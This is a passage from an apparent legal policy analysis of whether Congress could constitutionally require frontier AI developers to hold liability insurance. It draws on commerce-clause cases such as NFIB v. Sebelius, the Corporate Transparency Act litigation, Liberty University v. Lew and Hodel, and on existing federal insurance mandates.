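The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, gave opponents of broad federal power a promising law to challenge. It required companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them, because criminals were using anonymous shell companies to launder money. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, the challengers' lawyers, Grossman, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), say the requirement covered more than 30 million domestic entities. They argue that it applied to an entity because it existed, whether or not it ever did anything. Their clients include a small-business federation and the Libertarian Party of Mississippi.

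There is also a historical argument against federal power. James Madison proposed at the Constitutional Convention that Congress should be able to charter corporations, and the delegates rejected the idea. States have supervised companies ever since. This is good evidence that Congress has no general power over corporate charters, but weaker evidence that it cannot regulate a company already doing business.

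A federal trial court in Alabama and another in Texas sided with challengers to the Corporate Transparency Act. On 16 December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, reversed the Alabama decision in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Andrew Brasher reasoned that companies exist to make money and that the Act regulated how they operated after they were formed. In his view, the Act effectively banned anonymous business dealings, and Congress could rationally conclude that such dealings, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce.

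The challengers objected that the Act had no jurisdictional element. Brasher replied that a law regulating economic activity does not need one. The challengers also pointed to companies that operate within a single state, but he thought a few unusual cases could not invalidate the whole statute. Such a company could instead argue that the Act was unconstitutional as applied to it. A research laboratory could challenge an AI mandate in the same way, although the plaintiffs in *Raich* tried this and lost.

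Finally, the challengers said that the Act regulated inactivity, which the Court had refused to allow in the 2012 health care case. Brasher answered that the Act was aimed at active businesses and exempted dormant ones. This is his least convincing point, because the exemption covered only dormant companies that existed at the start of 2020. A company formed in 2021 that never did any business still had to report.

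In the Texas case, the trial court blocked the Act nationwide in December 2024, and the Supreme Court lifted that order the next month while the appeal continued. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, put the appeal on hold in August 2025, and the challengers then asked the Supreme Court to take the case before the Fifth Circuit ruled.

By then the Treasury had removed most of the burden. It exempted domestic companies in March 2025, and its final rule of August 2026 required foreign companies to report only their foreign owners and applicants. Sauer and colleagues could therefore defend the Act mainly under the foreign commerce power. They argued that no other appeals court had reached a conflicting decision and that the new rule made much of the Eleventh Circuit's analysis irrelevant. West Virginia and 24 other states had filed a brief at the Court, according to the docket for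 *No. 25-1201* (2026).

The Supreme Court declined to hear either case on 5 October 2026, as Pinner (2026) reported in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. Both refusals came in a list of orders on the first day of the term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling therefore binds trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a court in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, need not follow it.

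The Supreme Court may soon say more about the Necessary and Proper Clause. In October 2026 it agreed to review an 1868 ban on distilling spirits at home, after two appeals courts reached opposite results. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor at home*, the Fifth Circuit thought the ban was a poor way to protect tax revenue because it stops people from making spirits that the government could tax. A decision should come by early July 2027.

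Associated Press' *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits in private homes* reports that the government has urged the Court to avoid the interstate commerce question. A ruling could still matter for AI if the Court demands a closer fit between a law and the power it serves. Congress would then find it harder to apply the insurance mandate to a research laboratory just to stop companies from evading the mandate.

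### Why a few large firms are an easier case

The Corporate Transparency Act exempted companies with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in yearly sales. The remaining companies were mostly small, so the government had to rely on the combined effect of millions of them. In the formula above, *n* was enormous and *e* was often close to zero. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, each of which spends billions of dollars and sells across the country, so a court could find that even a single developer (*n* = 1) has a substantial effect on interstate commerce.

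A mandate would also apply because a company trains or sells a frontier model, not because it has filed papers with a state. It would not intrude much on subjects that states have traditionally controlled, unlike the gun law, which intruded on schools and crime.

The closest precedent is probably *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, the 1937 case that began the modern era of commerce power law. The company made steel in Pennsylvania with raw materials from other states and sold most of it elsewhere. The Court let Congress regulate its labour relations because a strike at the mills would have disrupted that trade. A frontier developer similarly turns chips and electricity into a product for a national market, so a court that accepts the 1937 decision should readily accept that Congress can regulate how the developer trains its models. The developer's size would not persuade Justice Thomas, however,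 because his definition of commerce excludes manufacturing at any scale.

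## The 2012 health care ruling and the limit on compelled purchases

A developer could accept that Congress may regulate both insurance and AI development but still argue, based on *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012), that Congress cannot make it buy a policy. In that case, five Supreme Court justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress order people to buy health insurance, although the Court upheld the requirement as a tax. The five justices objected to regulating people who were doing nothing, so their reasoning probably doesn't protect a company that is already training or selling frontier models. It does affect how Congress should word a mandate, and some developers at the edges of the industry would have a good case against one.

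### The health insurance mandate

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance from 2014. Many already had it through an employer or a government programme. The others had to buy a policy from a private insurer or make a payment with their income tax. According to the Supreme Court, an uninsured person would owe 2.5% of household income in 2016, but at least $695 and no more than the average premium for a basic policy. Florida and 12 other states sued on the day the President signed the Act. Thirteen more states, several individuals and the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business group, later joined them.

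The government's main argument was that uninsured people shift costs to everyone else. Hospitals have to treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay. In 2008, hospitals, doctors and other providers were not paid for $43 billion of the $116 billion of care they gave uninsured people. They raised prices to make up the loss, and Congress estimated that this added more than $1,000 a year to the average family's premium. Across millions of people, going without insurance therefore had a substantial effect on interstate commerce. The economic case for an AI mandate is similar, because an uninsured developer also leaves other people to pay for part of the harm it causes.

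The government also argued that the Act's other reforms would fail without the mandate. Insurers could no longer refuse sick customers or charge them more, so healthy people could wait until they fell ill before buying a policy. That would leave insurers with mostly sick customers and drive up premiums. Seven states had tried similar rules in the 1990s without a mandate, with disastrous results, and in Kentucky all but two insurers left. On this view, the mandate was a necessary part of regulating insurers, which everyone agreed Congress could do.

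### Roberts on doing nothing

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the word "regulate", which he read as requiring that some commerce already exist. The Constitution gives Congress separate powers to coin money and to regulate its value, and separate powers to raise armies and to make rules for them. If regulating a thing included creating it, the separate powers to create would be pointless. He added that the Court's earlier commerce cases, however broad, had all described the power as reaching "activity".

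He then argued that the government's reasoning would let Congress compel other purchases. Roscoe Filburn, the farmer who lost in *Wickard*, was at least growing wheat. But people who don't buy wheat also affect its price, so on the government's theory Congress could order them to buy some. Bad diets raise the country's medical costs by more than a lack of insurance does, so Congress could also order everyone to buy vegetables.

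The government replied that nearly everyone needs health care eventually, so the uninsured were already in that market. Roberts answered that someone who bought a car two years ago, and may buy another, is not active in the car market today. Congress can act before an existing business does damage, but it cannot regulate people now on the prediction that they will do business later. He also distinguished classes of activities, which Congress can regulate, from classes of people. The mandate mainly affected healthy young adults, a class defined by not having bought anything.

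### Why the Necessary and Proper Clause did not help

Roberts accepted that the mandate might be "necessary" to the other insurance reforms, since courts defer to Congress on that question, but he did not think it was "proper". Earlier cases under the Necessary and Proper Clause had let Congress add to a power it was already using, whereas the mandate would let Congress create the conditions it needed to use the power.

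Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the health insurance mandate with the law in *United States v. Comstock* (2010), where the Court let the federal government keep sexually dangerous prisoners confined after their sentences ended. Although no clause of the Constitution mentions such confinement, Congress can create crimes to enforce its listed powers and run prisons for the people who commit them, and it has some responsibility for what happens when it releases them. Those prisoners were already in federal custody, while the uninsured had no such connection to a federal scheme until the mandate brought them into one. Roberts also distinguished *Raich*, because the marijuana growers there wanted an exemption from a generally valid ban.

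An AI mandate would look more like *Comstock*. If Congress had already required frontier developers to test their models and report accidents, a duty to insure would help enforce rules that already applied to them. Roberts contrasted the health mandate with laws for people who "by some preexisting activity bring themselves within the sphere of federal regulation", a description that fits a company that trains a frontier model.

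### The joint dissent and Justice Ginsburg's answer

Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented together because they would have struck down the whole Act. They agreed with Roberts's conclusion on the commerce power but did not join his opinion. They accepted, consistent with the 1944 ruling, that buying and selling health insurance is commerce, but they objected that an order to buy insurance creates commerce instead of regulating it. They argued that Congress can control the quality and even the price of the food people buy, but can't tell them when to buy food or what to buy.

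They particularly objected to making healthy people outside the insurance market pay for the effects of regulating insurers. Congress had required insurers to cover sick customers at a loss, and it offset that loss by requiring healthy people to buy insurance. An AI mandate with risk-based premiums would not do this, because each developer would pay for its own risk. A flat premium would come closer, because careful developers would subsidise careless ones, but all of them would still be in the industry that Congress was regulating.

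Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four justices who would have upheld the mandate under the commerce power, thought the uninsured were active enough in the health care market for Congress to regulate them. More than 60% of them visited a doctor's office or emergency room each year, and nearly 90% did so within five years. No one could predict which of them would need care next. In her view, Congress was only setting the terms on which people pay for something they already use.

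Justice Ginsburg also doubted that courts could tell activity from inactivity. She argued that a person without insurance could be described as self-insuring, and that Filburn's offence in Wickard v. Filburn could be described as a failure to buy wheat. Chief Justice Roberts replied that people who don't buy insurance are no more active in a self-insurance market than people who do nothing are active in a market for rest. The joint dissenters called her point wordplay.

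Ginsburg is right that the line between activity and inactivity often depends on how conduct is described, and Roberts conceded that an economist might not see a difference. But this matters less for AI than it did for health care, because a company running a data centre full of chips is clearly doing something. The term "self-insurance" is also more plausible for a developer than for a person without health insurance, because the developer creates a new risk whenever it trains or releases a model without cover.

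Ginsburg pointed out that Congress already required people who were doing nothing to report for jury duty and register for the draft, and that in 1792 it had required militia members to buy guns. Roberts answered that these laws rest on other powers, such as the power to organise the militia. That seems a fair answer about the commerce clause, but it also shows that the Constitution contains no general rule against compelled purchases. A developer that relied on *NFIB* would be arguing about the limits of the commerce power rather than claiming a right to refuse compelled purchases.

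### Counting the votes

The justices formed different majorities on different questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the commerce power support an order to buy health insurance? | Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan | Roberts, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas, Alito |
| Does the Necessary and Proper Clause support it? | Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan | Roberts, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas, Alito |
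| Can the payment stand as a tax? | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas, Alito |
| Could Congress threaten states' existing Medicaid money to make them expand the programme? | Ginsburg, Sotomayor | Roberts, Breyer, Kagan, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas, Alito |

Five justices rejected the commerce argument, but they did not join one opinion on it. Roberts wrote that part alone, and the other four dissented. Because the Court upheld the mandate anyway, some lawyers regard the commerce discussion as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed for the result and so don't bind lower courts.

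Roberts tried to preempt the objection that his commerce clause analysis was dicta. He said the statute reads more naturally as a command than as a tax, so he had no reason to consider the tax reading until he had ruled out the commerce power. The part of his opinion on taxation is better evidence that the analysis is a holding, because Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined it, making a majority of five. In that part, he wrote that "the Court today holds" that people are safe from regulation under the commerce clause if they abstain from the regulated activity.

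Lower courts have mostly avoided deciding whether the ruling's commerce reasoning is binding. In *United States v. Henry* (2012), a case about a homemade machine gun, the Ninth Circuit noted considerable debate over the question. The First Circuit declined to give an opinion in another gun case, *United States v. Roszkowski* (2012). In *United States v. Robbins* (2013), the Second Circuit was unsure whether the discussion was more than dicta, but upheld a federal registration law for sex offenders anyway because the defendant had travelled between states. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, applied the commerce reasoning as law in 2019, in a later challenge to the same health mandate.

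The Ninth Circuit matters most because it covers California. Even there, a trial judge would be unlikely to ignore a conclusion that five justices reached after full argument, so Congress should assume the conclusion is binding.

### Testing a conditional mandate

If Congress barred anyone from training or selling a frontier model without liability insurance, a company that did neither would not have to buy a policy. This is a conditional mandate, and its supporters can defend it by arguing that the developers it covers have already entered commerce.

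Roberts cited several valid laws of this kind, including labour rules for utility companies and bans on discrimination by hotels and restaurants. The hotel case is especially useful because the law in effect made the owner do business with guests he would have turned away. Congress could require those transactions because he had chosen to run a hotel.

A company's activity in one market can't justify making it buy whatever Congress likes in another, since that reasoning would let Congress make AI developers buy vegetables. Roberts stressed that getting health care and buying health insurance are different transactions, at different times and with different providers, and a developer could say the same about training a model and insuring it. But he was describing people who might not need much care for years or decades, while a developer's policy would cover harm from what it is doing now.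 Congress should make that link explicit by requiring cover only for harm from the models that trigger the duty to insure.

Supporters can also argue that a power to forbid an activity includes a power to attach conditions to it. The Court upheld Congress's ban on growing marijuana at home. If Congress could likewise ban training above some amount of computing power, it could presumably take the milder step of allowing only insured companies to do it.

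This reasoning has limits. Even if Congress could ban frontier training altogether, it could not reserve it for companies that praise the President, because that condition would violate a separate right. A condition should also relate to the reason for regulating. Insurance easily does, since unpaid damage is one of the main reasons to worry about uninsured training. The developer can also avoid the duty by staying out of frontier training, a choice Roberts thought the uninsured lacked. That choice would be hard for a company whose whole business is frontier AI, but Filburn and the hotel owner had no easier one.

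The mandate's wording still matters. A company that isn't training anything could challenge a requirement that "every AI company shall maintain $10 billion of cover." A rule that "no company may begin a covered training run without $10 billion of cover" would reach nearly all the same developers and be much easier to defend. The penalty should likewise be for training or selling without cover, not for failing to buy a policy.

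### Liberty University and the employer mandate

The closest ruling on a duty for businesses is the Fourth Circuit's *Liberty University, Inc. v. Jacob Lew* (2013), which concerned the Affordable Care Act's separate requirement that large employers offer their staff affordable health cover or face a charge. The Supreme Court had not addressed this employer mandate in its 2012 decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Employer health mandate upheld*.

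The mandate applied to employers with at least 50 full-time employees. They owed nothing unless at least one employee received federal help to pay for insurance. An employer that offered no adequate coverage then owed $2,000 a year for every full-time employee after the first 30. If it offered coverage that cost too much or covered too little, it owed $3,000 for each employee who received the federal help, up to the amount it would have owed for offering nothing.

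Liberty, a Christian university in Virginia, had about 3,900 full-time staff. If it had offered them no health insurance, it would have owed $2,000 for each of 3,870 of them, or $7.74 million a year. It already offered health plans, but it feared that officials would find them inadequate and that complying would raise its costs. It sued on the day the Act became law. After a trial court dismissed the case, the Fourth Circuit held in 2011 that a federal statute barred the suit until someone had paid the charge. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *NFIB*.

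This time the judges reached the merits. Liberty argued that Congress was making employers buy an unwanted product, just as it had done to individuals. The government answered that health cover is part of workers' pay, which Congress has long regulated. It added that workers may refuse better jobs in other states for fear of losing their insurance. Employers that offer no cover also gain an unfair advantage over those that do, and their uninsured workers' unpaid hospital bills raise everyone else's premiums.

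The three judges sided with the government. They reasoned that all employers engage in economic activity because they hire people, so the mandate did not make them enter commerce and only changed the terms of something they already did. The judges compared it to minimum wage and overtime rules. They also said employers did not have to buy anything, because an employer could pay its workers' medical bills directly. In 2011, 68.5% of workers in insurance plans at firms with 50 or more employees were in such self-insured plans.

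The judges assumed without deciding that the commerce reasoning in *NFIB* was binding, and held that the employer mandate satisfied it. They separately upheld the charge as a tax. A post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy described the rejection of Liberty's commerce argument as unsurprising.

Much of this reasoning applies to an AI insurance mandate. A frontier developer counts as engaged in economic activity for the same reasons an employer does, and more obviously than a non-profit university does. The argument about unfair competition also applies, since an uninsured developer can undercut an insured one.

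### Why the employer ruling may not extend to AI

A developer would argue that the employer mandate the Fourth Circuit upheld was a rule about wages. It changed only the terms of an existing transaction, while a duty to insure would require a new one. An employer already has a contract with its workers, and health cover is one way of paying them under it. Congress had regulated such contracts since the 1930s. An AI developer has no contract with most of the strangers it might harm, and might never otherwise have dealt with its insurer.

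The court relied on the fact that Liberty could self-insure and so comply without buying a policy from anyone. If Congress made even rich developers buy a policy, as Weil's plan would probably require, they would have a stronger objection, because they could say that this is exactly the unwanted purchase the court said Liberty did not have to make. If Congress instead accepted a bond or the developer's own assets, the mandate would be much closer to the employer case.

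The developer could add that the court had a separate reason to uphold the charge, which was that it counted as a tax. The decision also binds only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, so a judge in San Francisco could disagree with it.

These distinctions are reasonable but probably not enough for a company that is training or selling frontier models. The commerce reasoning in *NFIB* depends on whether someone is already active, and it does not limit Congress to changing the terms of existing contracts. The Fourth Circuit's point about self-insurance was an additional reason, offered after it had concluded that employers were in commerce. A developer would have better prospects if the justices extended *NFIB* to purchases by active businesses, and it could quote the joint dissent's complaint about compelling people to buy things. The developer would still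 have to explain why Congress can make a hotel accept guests but can't make a dangerous business insure.

### Four hard cases

A firm might release a model's weights, then stop all AI work and become a consultancy while thousands of people still run copies of the model. If Congress ordered the firm to keep buying insurance every year, it could compare itself to Roberts's car owner, whose purchase two years ago did not make him active in the car market today. The government would answer that an old car purchase endangers nobody, while the weights may still cause harm. That risk is a sensible reason for the firm to remain liable, but it doesn't make the firm active in AI again.

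The safer course is to require a developer to prepay for several years of coverage or post a bond before it publishes a model's weights. Five years would match the period of liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. If the firm still trained or sold other models, Congress could also make coverage for the old weights a condition of continuing that work. Neither requirement would apply to a firm that released its weights before the law took effect and then left the industry. That firm would have a stronger *NFIB* argument than any other that had built a frontier model.

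Timing causes a different problem for a start-up that has raised $2 billion and plans its first frontier training run for next year. The start-up is certainly engaged in commerce, since it is hiring people and buying chips. But if Congress ordered it to insure now against a model it may never train, the duty would rest on the sort of prediction that Roberts refused to accept. Congress can avoid this problem by forbidding the start-up to begin the run without insurance. The start-up would then have to buy a policy beforehand, and might have to show a certificate 30 days before the run, but only if it chose to go ahead.

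*NFIB* would help academics and hobbyists who train models less than they might expect, because training a model is an activity. They have a stronger argument under *Lopez*, that this activity isn't economic. *NFIB* would matter if Congress based the duty on what people are rather than what they do. Requiring AI insurance of every university with a computer science department would regulate universities for existing, while requiring it only of those that train a model above the threshold would regulate an activity. Few academics and no ordinary hobbyist could afford 10²⁶ operations. But a careless definition might count the original developer's computing toward the total of someone who adjusts a published model at home. That person would then need billions of dollars of insurance, which would amount to a ban.

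A duty to join an industry pool is harder to assess. Each developer would have to contract with its rivals and help pay for their accidents as well as its own, which resembles the subsidy that the joint dissenters objected to. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory pension scheme for railway workers partly because it pooled the money of separate railways. Ginsburg cited that case as an example of the hostility to economic regulation that the Court had since abandoned, and the decision would carry little weight today.

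The developers in a pool would also differ from the healthy young adults in *NFIB* because they would all be in the business that the pool insures. Congress could probably use its commerce power to make membership a condition of training frontier models. A member that left the industry would have a stronger objection if the pool charged it for an accident that happened after it left. Congress could reduce that problem by making developers agree, as a condition of entering the business, to pay for a fixed period after they leave.

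### The payment as a tax

After rejecting the commerce argument, Roberts asked whether the health mandate could be read as a tax on people without insurance. He admitted this wasn't the most natural reading, since the Act said people "shall" have insurance and called the payment a "penalty". But courts should uphold a statute if they can fairly read it as constitutional, and the label doesn't determine whether a payment is a tax for constitutional purposes.

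The Supreme Court looked at how the payment worked. People paid it with their tax returns, it varied with income, and the government expected it to raise about $4 billion a year by 2017. The payment could never exceed the price of insurance and would usually be far less. A person earning $35,000 would owe about $60 for a month without insurance, while a policy would cost around $400. The IRS collected the payment but could not prosecute people who failed to make it. Someone who paid had complied with the law, and about four million people a year were expected to pay.

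Roberts compared the payment owed by people without health insurance with the so-called tax on child labour that the Court struck down in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). The child labour charge was a punishment because a company owed 10% of its net income however small the violation, owed it only if it knew the children were under age, and faced enforcement partly by the Department of Labor.

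The joint dissenters objected that Congress had written a penalty and that the Court should not rewrite it as a tax. Roberts replied with a hypothetical law requiring anyone whose house lacked energy-efficient windows to pay the IRS $50. He argued that everyone would recognise this as a tax, whatever Congress called it. Roberts also acknowledged that it might be troubling to let Congress tax people for doing nothing if it couldn't regulate them for it. He answered that the Constitution does not guarantee that people can avoid taxes by staying inactive, since it expressly mentions taxes that everyone pays just for existing.

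### Drafting a tax on uninsured developers

Congress could use the same power to tax any company that trains or sells a frontier model, in proportion to the gap between the cover the company holds (*c*) and the amount Congress wants it to hold (*C*). The tax would be *t × (C − c)*, where *t* is the tax rate. If *C* were $30 billion and *t* were 0.08%, a company with no insurance would pay $24 million a year, one with $20 billion of cover would pay $8 million, and a fully insured one would pay nothing.

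To stay close to the health care payment, Congress should put the tax in the Internal Revenue Code and have the tax service collect it. The tax should apply whether or not the developer knew that its policy fell short, and a developer that paid it should face no other consequence for being uninsured. Congress should also tax the developer's activity rather than its ownership of chips or model weights. A tax on owning personal property may count as a direct tax, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. Bills that raise revenue must also start in the House of Representatives. Liberty University tried to use that rule against the Affordable Care Act, but raised it too late for the court to consider.

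Calling the payment a tax helps the government procedurally. Under the Anti-Injunction Act, people generally can't sue to stop the collection of a tax, but must pay it first and then ask for a refund. The rule didn't apply to the health care payment because Congress had called it a penalty. If Congress plainly called the AI charge a tax, developers would probably have to pay before they could challenge it.

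The main difficulty is setting the amount of the tax. In the earlier example, $30 billion of cover cost $30 million a year and the tax was $24 million, so a developer would save $6 million by staying uninsured. It would buy insurance only if protection against smaller accidents was worth at least $6 million to it. A rate of 0.12% would raise the tax to $36 million and make insurance the cheaper choice, but the tax would then exceed the price of insurance, which the health care payment could never do.

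The justices did not decide exactly where a tax becomes a penalty, but they noted that the Court had upheld taxes meant to discourage the sale of marijuana and sawed-off shotguns, and that taxes can make up more than half the price of cigarettes. A $36 million tax on a company that spends billions on AI therefore has a good chance of being upheld. A charge of 10% of the company's income for any gap in its cover, however small, would closely resemble the child labour tax. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day would too, if Congress applied it to uninsured developers. It could reach $365 million a year, about 12 times the premium, and it would punish a violation of the law.

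A tax also gives Congress less control than a ban. Roberts emphasised that a person who pays a tax may lawfully carry on, so a developer could treat $36 million as a cost of doing business and train without an insurer watching. Congress could make up for some of this by spending the revenue on a fund for victims. It could also vary the rate with computing power or safety test results, but officials would then have to judge the risk themselves, and Weil preferred insurers partly to avoid that.

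The commerce power probably supports a ban on uninsured frontier training, so the tax is more useful as a fallback. Congress could write the tax as a separate section that takes effect only if a court strikes down the ban. It should not add a fine to the ban and rely on a court to treat the fine as a tax, because Roberts's reading depended on going without insurance being otherwise lawful.

### What happened when the tax fell to zero

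In December 2017 Congress reduced the payment for going without health insurance to zero, starting in 2019, but left the mandate in the law. Texas and other states argued that a payment of zero raises no revenue and so cannot be a tax, which left only a command to buy insurance, and five justices had said Congress could not give such a command. A federal trial judge in Texas agreed in 2018 and declared the whole Act invalid. The Fifth Circuit agreed about the mandate but told the judge to reconsider whether the rest of the Act was invalid.

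The Supreme Court ended the case in *California v. Texas* (2021) without deciding whether the mandate was constitutional. It held 7–2 that the challengers could not sue because the unenforceable mandate had not injured them. The Affordable Care Act stayed in force, and the Court did not revisit its 2012 reasoning about the commerce power.

A tax on uninsured AI developers would have the same weakness. A later Congress could disable it by cutting the amount to zero, and might do so through the budget process used in 2017, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A ban under the commerce power would not depend on raising revenue. Congress would have to repeal it or remove its penalties, and without penalties few developers would have much reason to obey it.

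## Federal laws that already make businesses insure

Companies that carry freight, passengers, oil or satellites already work under conditional mandates, and so do coal mine operators. Federal law makes each of them hold insurance, or prove in some other accepted way that it can pay claims, if it wants to stay in the business. Nuclear operators have a similar duty under a law with several unusual features. These are six other examples:

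| Law | What triggers the duty | Minimum amount | Accepted proof | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor Carrier Act of 1980 | Carrying freight between states for hire in a truck rated at 10,001 pounds or more; some hazardous loads within one state | $750,000, or $1 million to $5 million for hazardous loads | Insurance, surety bond or approved self-insurance | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Fines and loss of registration |
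| Airline insurance rules | Operating as an airline | Usually $20 million per aircraft for people on the ground and their property, plus $300,000 × 75% of the passenger seats | Insurance or approved self-insurance plan | Department of Transportation | The airline's certificate lapses |
| Commercial space launch law | Launching or re-entering under a federal licence | A modelled loss, up to $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property | Insurance or other proof of ability to pay | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Fines and loss of the licence |
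| Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Using a vessel over 300 gross tons in US waters, with an exception for some barges | The vessel's maximum liability under the Act, which rises with tonnage | Insurance, surety bond, guarantee, letter of credit or self-insurance | Coast Guard | Fines, detention or seizure of the vessel |
| Black Lung Benefits Act | Operating a coal mine | All the benefits the operator owes, with no fixed sum | Insurance or approved self-insurance | Department of Labor | Daily fines; company officers become personally liable |
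| Surface Mining Act of 1977 | Getting a permit to mine coal from the surface | $300,000 per occurrence and $500,000 in aggregate | Insurance or approved self-insurance | State regulator or Interior Department | No permit |

All six laws let a company comply without buying a policy. This makes them good precedents for requiring AI developers to prove that they can pay, but weaker ones for requiring rich developers to buy insurance.

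### How the laws set the amount

A fixed sum is the simplest approach, but inflation reduces its value. *Financial responsibility, minimum levels* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists a $750,000 minimum for ordinary freight under the date January 1985. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still lists the same figure. Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the minimum has lost about two-thirds of its value.

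The trucking rules require more insurance for more dangerous cargo. The Code of Federal Regulations requires $750,000 of cover for a large truck full of furniture, but $5 million for a van carrying any quantity of certain explosives. Some of the hazardous cargo rules also apply to companies that carry their own goods within one state. A chemical company moving its own product between two Texas plants sells nothing on that trip, just as a developer sells nothing when it uses a model internally. The comparison isn't perfect, because trucks and highways are part of the transport system that Congress has special power to protect.

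The eCFR's *Financial responsibility, minimum levels* section requires $5 million of coverage for a bus or van with 16 seats and $1.5 million for one with 15. An AI mandate based on training computation would create a similar jump, and some developers would keep their computation just below the threshold.

For airline passengers, the eCFR requires liability cover of $300,000 times 75% of the aircraft's seats, so a 200-seat aircraft needs $45 million. It also needs $20 million for people and property on the ground, for a total of $65 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility* section, an airline's certificate does not stay in effect without approved cover, so the sanction applies without a prosecution.

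Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The Act sets a double-hulled tanker's liability at the greater of $1,900 per gross ton or $16 million, before inflation adjustments, and requires proof that the owner can pay that amount. For a 50,000-ton tanker, that is at least $95 million. Victims can claim directly from the guarantor. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's shipping refused to give guarantees on those terms, but specialist companies offered them, and tankers kept serving US ports. AI developers might not find willing guarantors, because insurers had decades of oil spills to study but have no similar record for AI.

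The black lung law covers a company's own workers rather than third parties, so it resembles the employer health mandate more than an AI mandate. It is most useful as a warning about self-insurance. Between 2014 and 2016, several self-insured coal companies went bankrupt without enough collateral to pay the benefits they owed, and a federal trust fund took on hundreds of millions of dollars in liability. A frontier developer could fail the same way but faster, because much of its value depends on investors' confidence, which might vanish on the day its model caused a disaster.

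### The surface mining policy

Surface mining is the closest of the six to AI development. Trucks, ships and aircraft move things between states, while a mine stays in one place and produces something for a national market, as a data centre does when it trains a model. Removing the soil and rock above the coal, often with explosives, can damage nearby homes and water supplies.

Under the U.S. Code, applicants for a mining permit must submit a certificate from an insurance company authorised to do business in the United States, or show that they meet state or federal self-insurance requirements. The policy must cover injury and property damage in an amount "adequate to compensate" anyone entitled to compensation under state law. Congress therefore required the insurance while leaving the states to decide when a mining company is liable, and it could do the same for AI developers.

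The eCFR's *Terms and conditions for liability insurance* section sets the minimum for "adequate" cover at $300,000 per occurrence and $500,000 in aggregate. These sums might pay for a cracked foundation or a poisoned well, but they would cover little of the damage from a disaster like the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, when a coal-waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The flood would have counted as one occurrence, so a minimum policy would have paid at most $300,000, or about $2,400 for each death if the survivors received nothing. An AI statute that required "adequate" cover could end up with a minimum that is also too low if the agency chose a figure that every developer could easily afford.

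Other parts of the rule would suit AI better. The insurer must agree to tell the regulator if it ends the policy, fails to renew it or changes it substantially. The policy must also last until the operator has finished restoring the land, which can be long after it sells its last coal. An AI policy could similarly continue while a developer withdraws a model.

The operator must separately post a performance bond, which protects the public by guaranteeing that someone will restore the land if the operator doesn't. The insurance covers neighbours against accidents.

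### What the Supreme Court decided in 1981

Congress held its first hearings on what became the Surface Mining Act in 1968, and President Gerald Ford vetoed two bills before President Jimmy Carter signed one in August 1977. Coal producers and landowners in Virginia sued the next year, arguing that Congress was regulating the use of private land, which they said was local and not commerce. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) recounts that trial courts in Tennessee and Iowa rejected constitutional challenges, while those in Virginia and Indiana declared parts of the Act invalid.

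In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act without dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress had a rational basis for finding that surface mining substantially affects interstate commerce. A House committee had reported that acid drainage from mines had ruined an estimated 11,000 miles of streams, and mining also caused floods and destroyed farmland.

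Marshall also relied on competition between states. If one state made its mines restore the land and another didn't, coal from the second state would be cheaper, and the first would be under pressure to weaken its rules. The same could happen if California alone made AI developers insure, since a developer can train its next model in another state more easily than a mining company can relocate.

*Hodel* also helps supporters who want to rely on the damage AI might do. In the later cases on school guns and gender-motivated violence, the Court refused to treat the social harm from the regulated conduct as a sufficient link to commerce. In *Hodel* it accepted evidence of environmental harm because mining coal for sale is already economic activity. Training a commercial model is also economic activity, so findings about possible damage should carry more weight for AI than they did for guns.

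However, the Court did not rule on the insurance clause. The Virginia plaintiffs challenged the Act's interim programme, which mostly concerned how operators mined and restored land. The U.S. Code's *Application Requirements* (2023) section requires an insurance certificate in permit applications under a permanent state or federal programme, and those programmes had not begun when the plaintiffs sued.

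The challengers in *Hodel v. Indiana*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same day, didn't contest the insurance clause either. They challenged 21 other provisions, including a soil survey requirement in the same section as the insurance clause and a rule on when an operator could get its performance bond back. Neither case therefore holds that Congress may make a company buy liability insurance.

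The Indiana decision still offers some support. Marshall wrote that the government did not have to justify a provision of a complex programme separately if the provision was "an integral part of the regulatory program" and the programme as a whole was valid. On that reasoning, an insurance requirement would be safer inside a statute like the FRONTIER Act, alongside its audits and incident reports, than in a statute of its own.

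But a similar argument for the health insurance mandate failed in 2012, even though the mandate was important to the rest of that law. Making an insurance requirement part of a larger programme probably isn't enough if the programme reaches people who are doing nothing. The Surface Mining Act avoids this problem because only people who want to mine coal need a policy.

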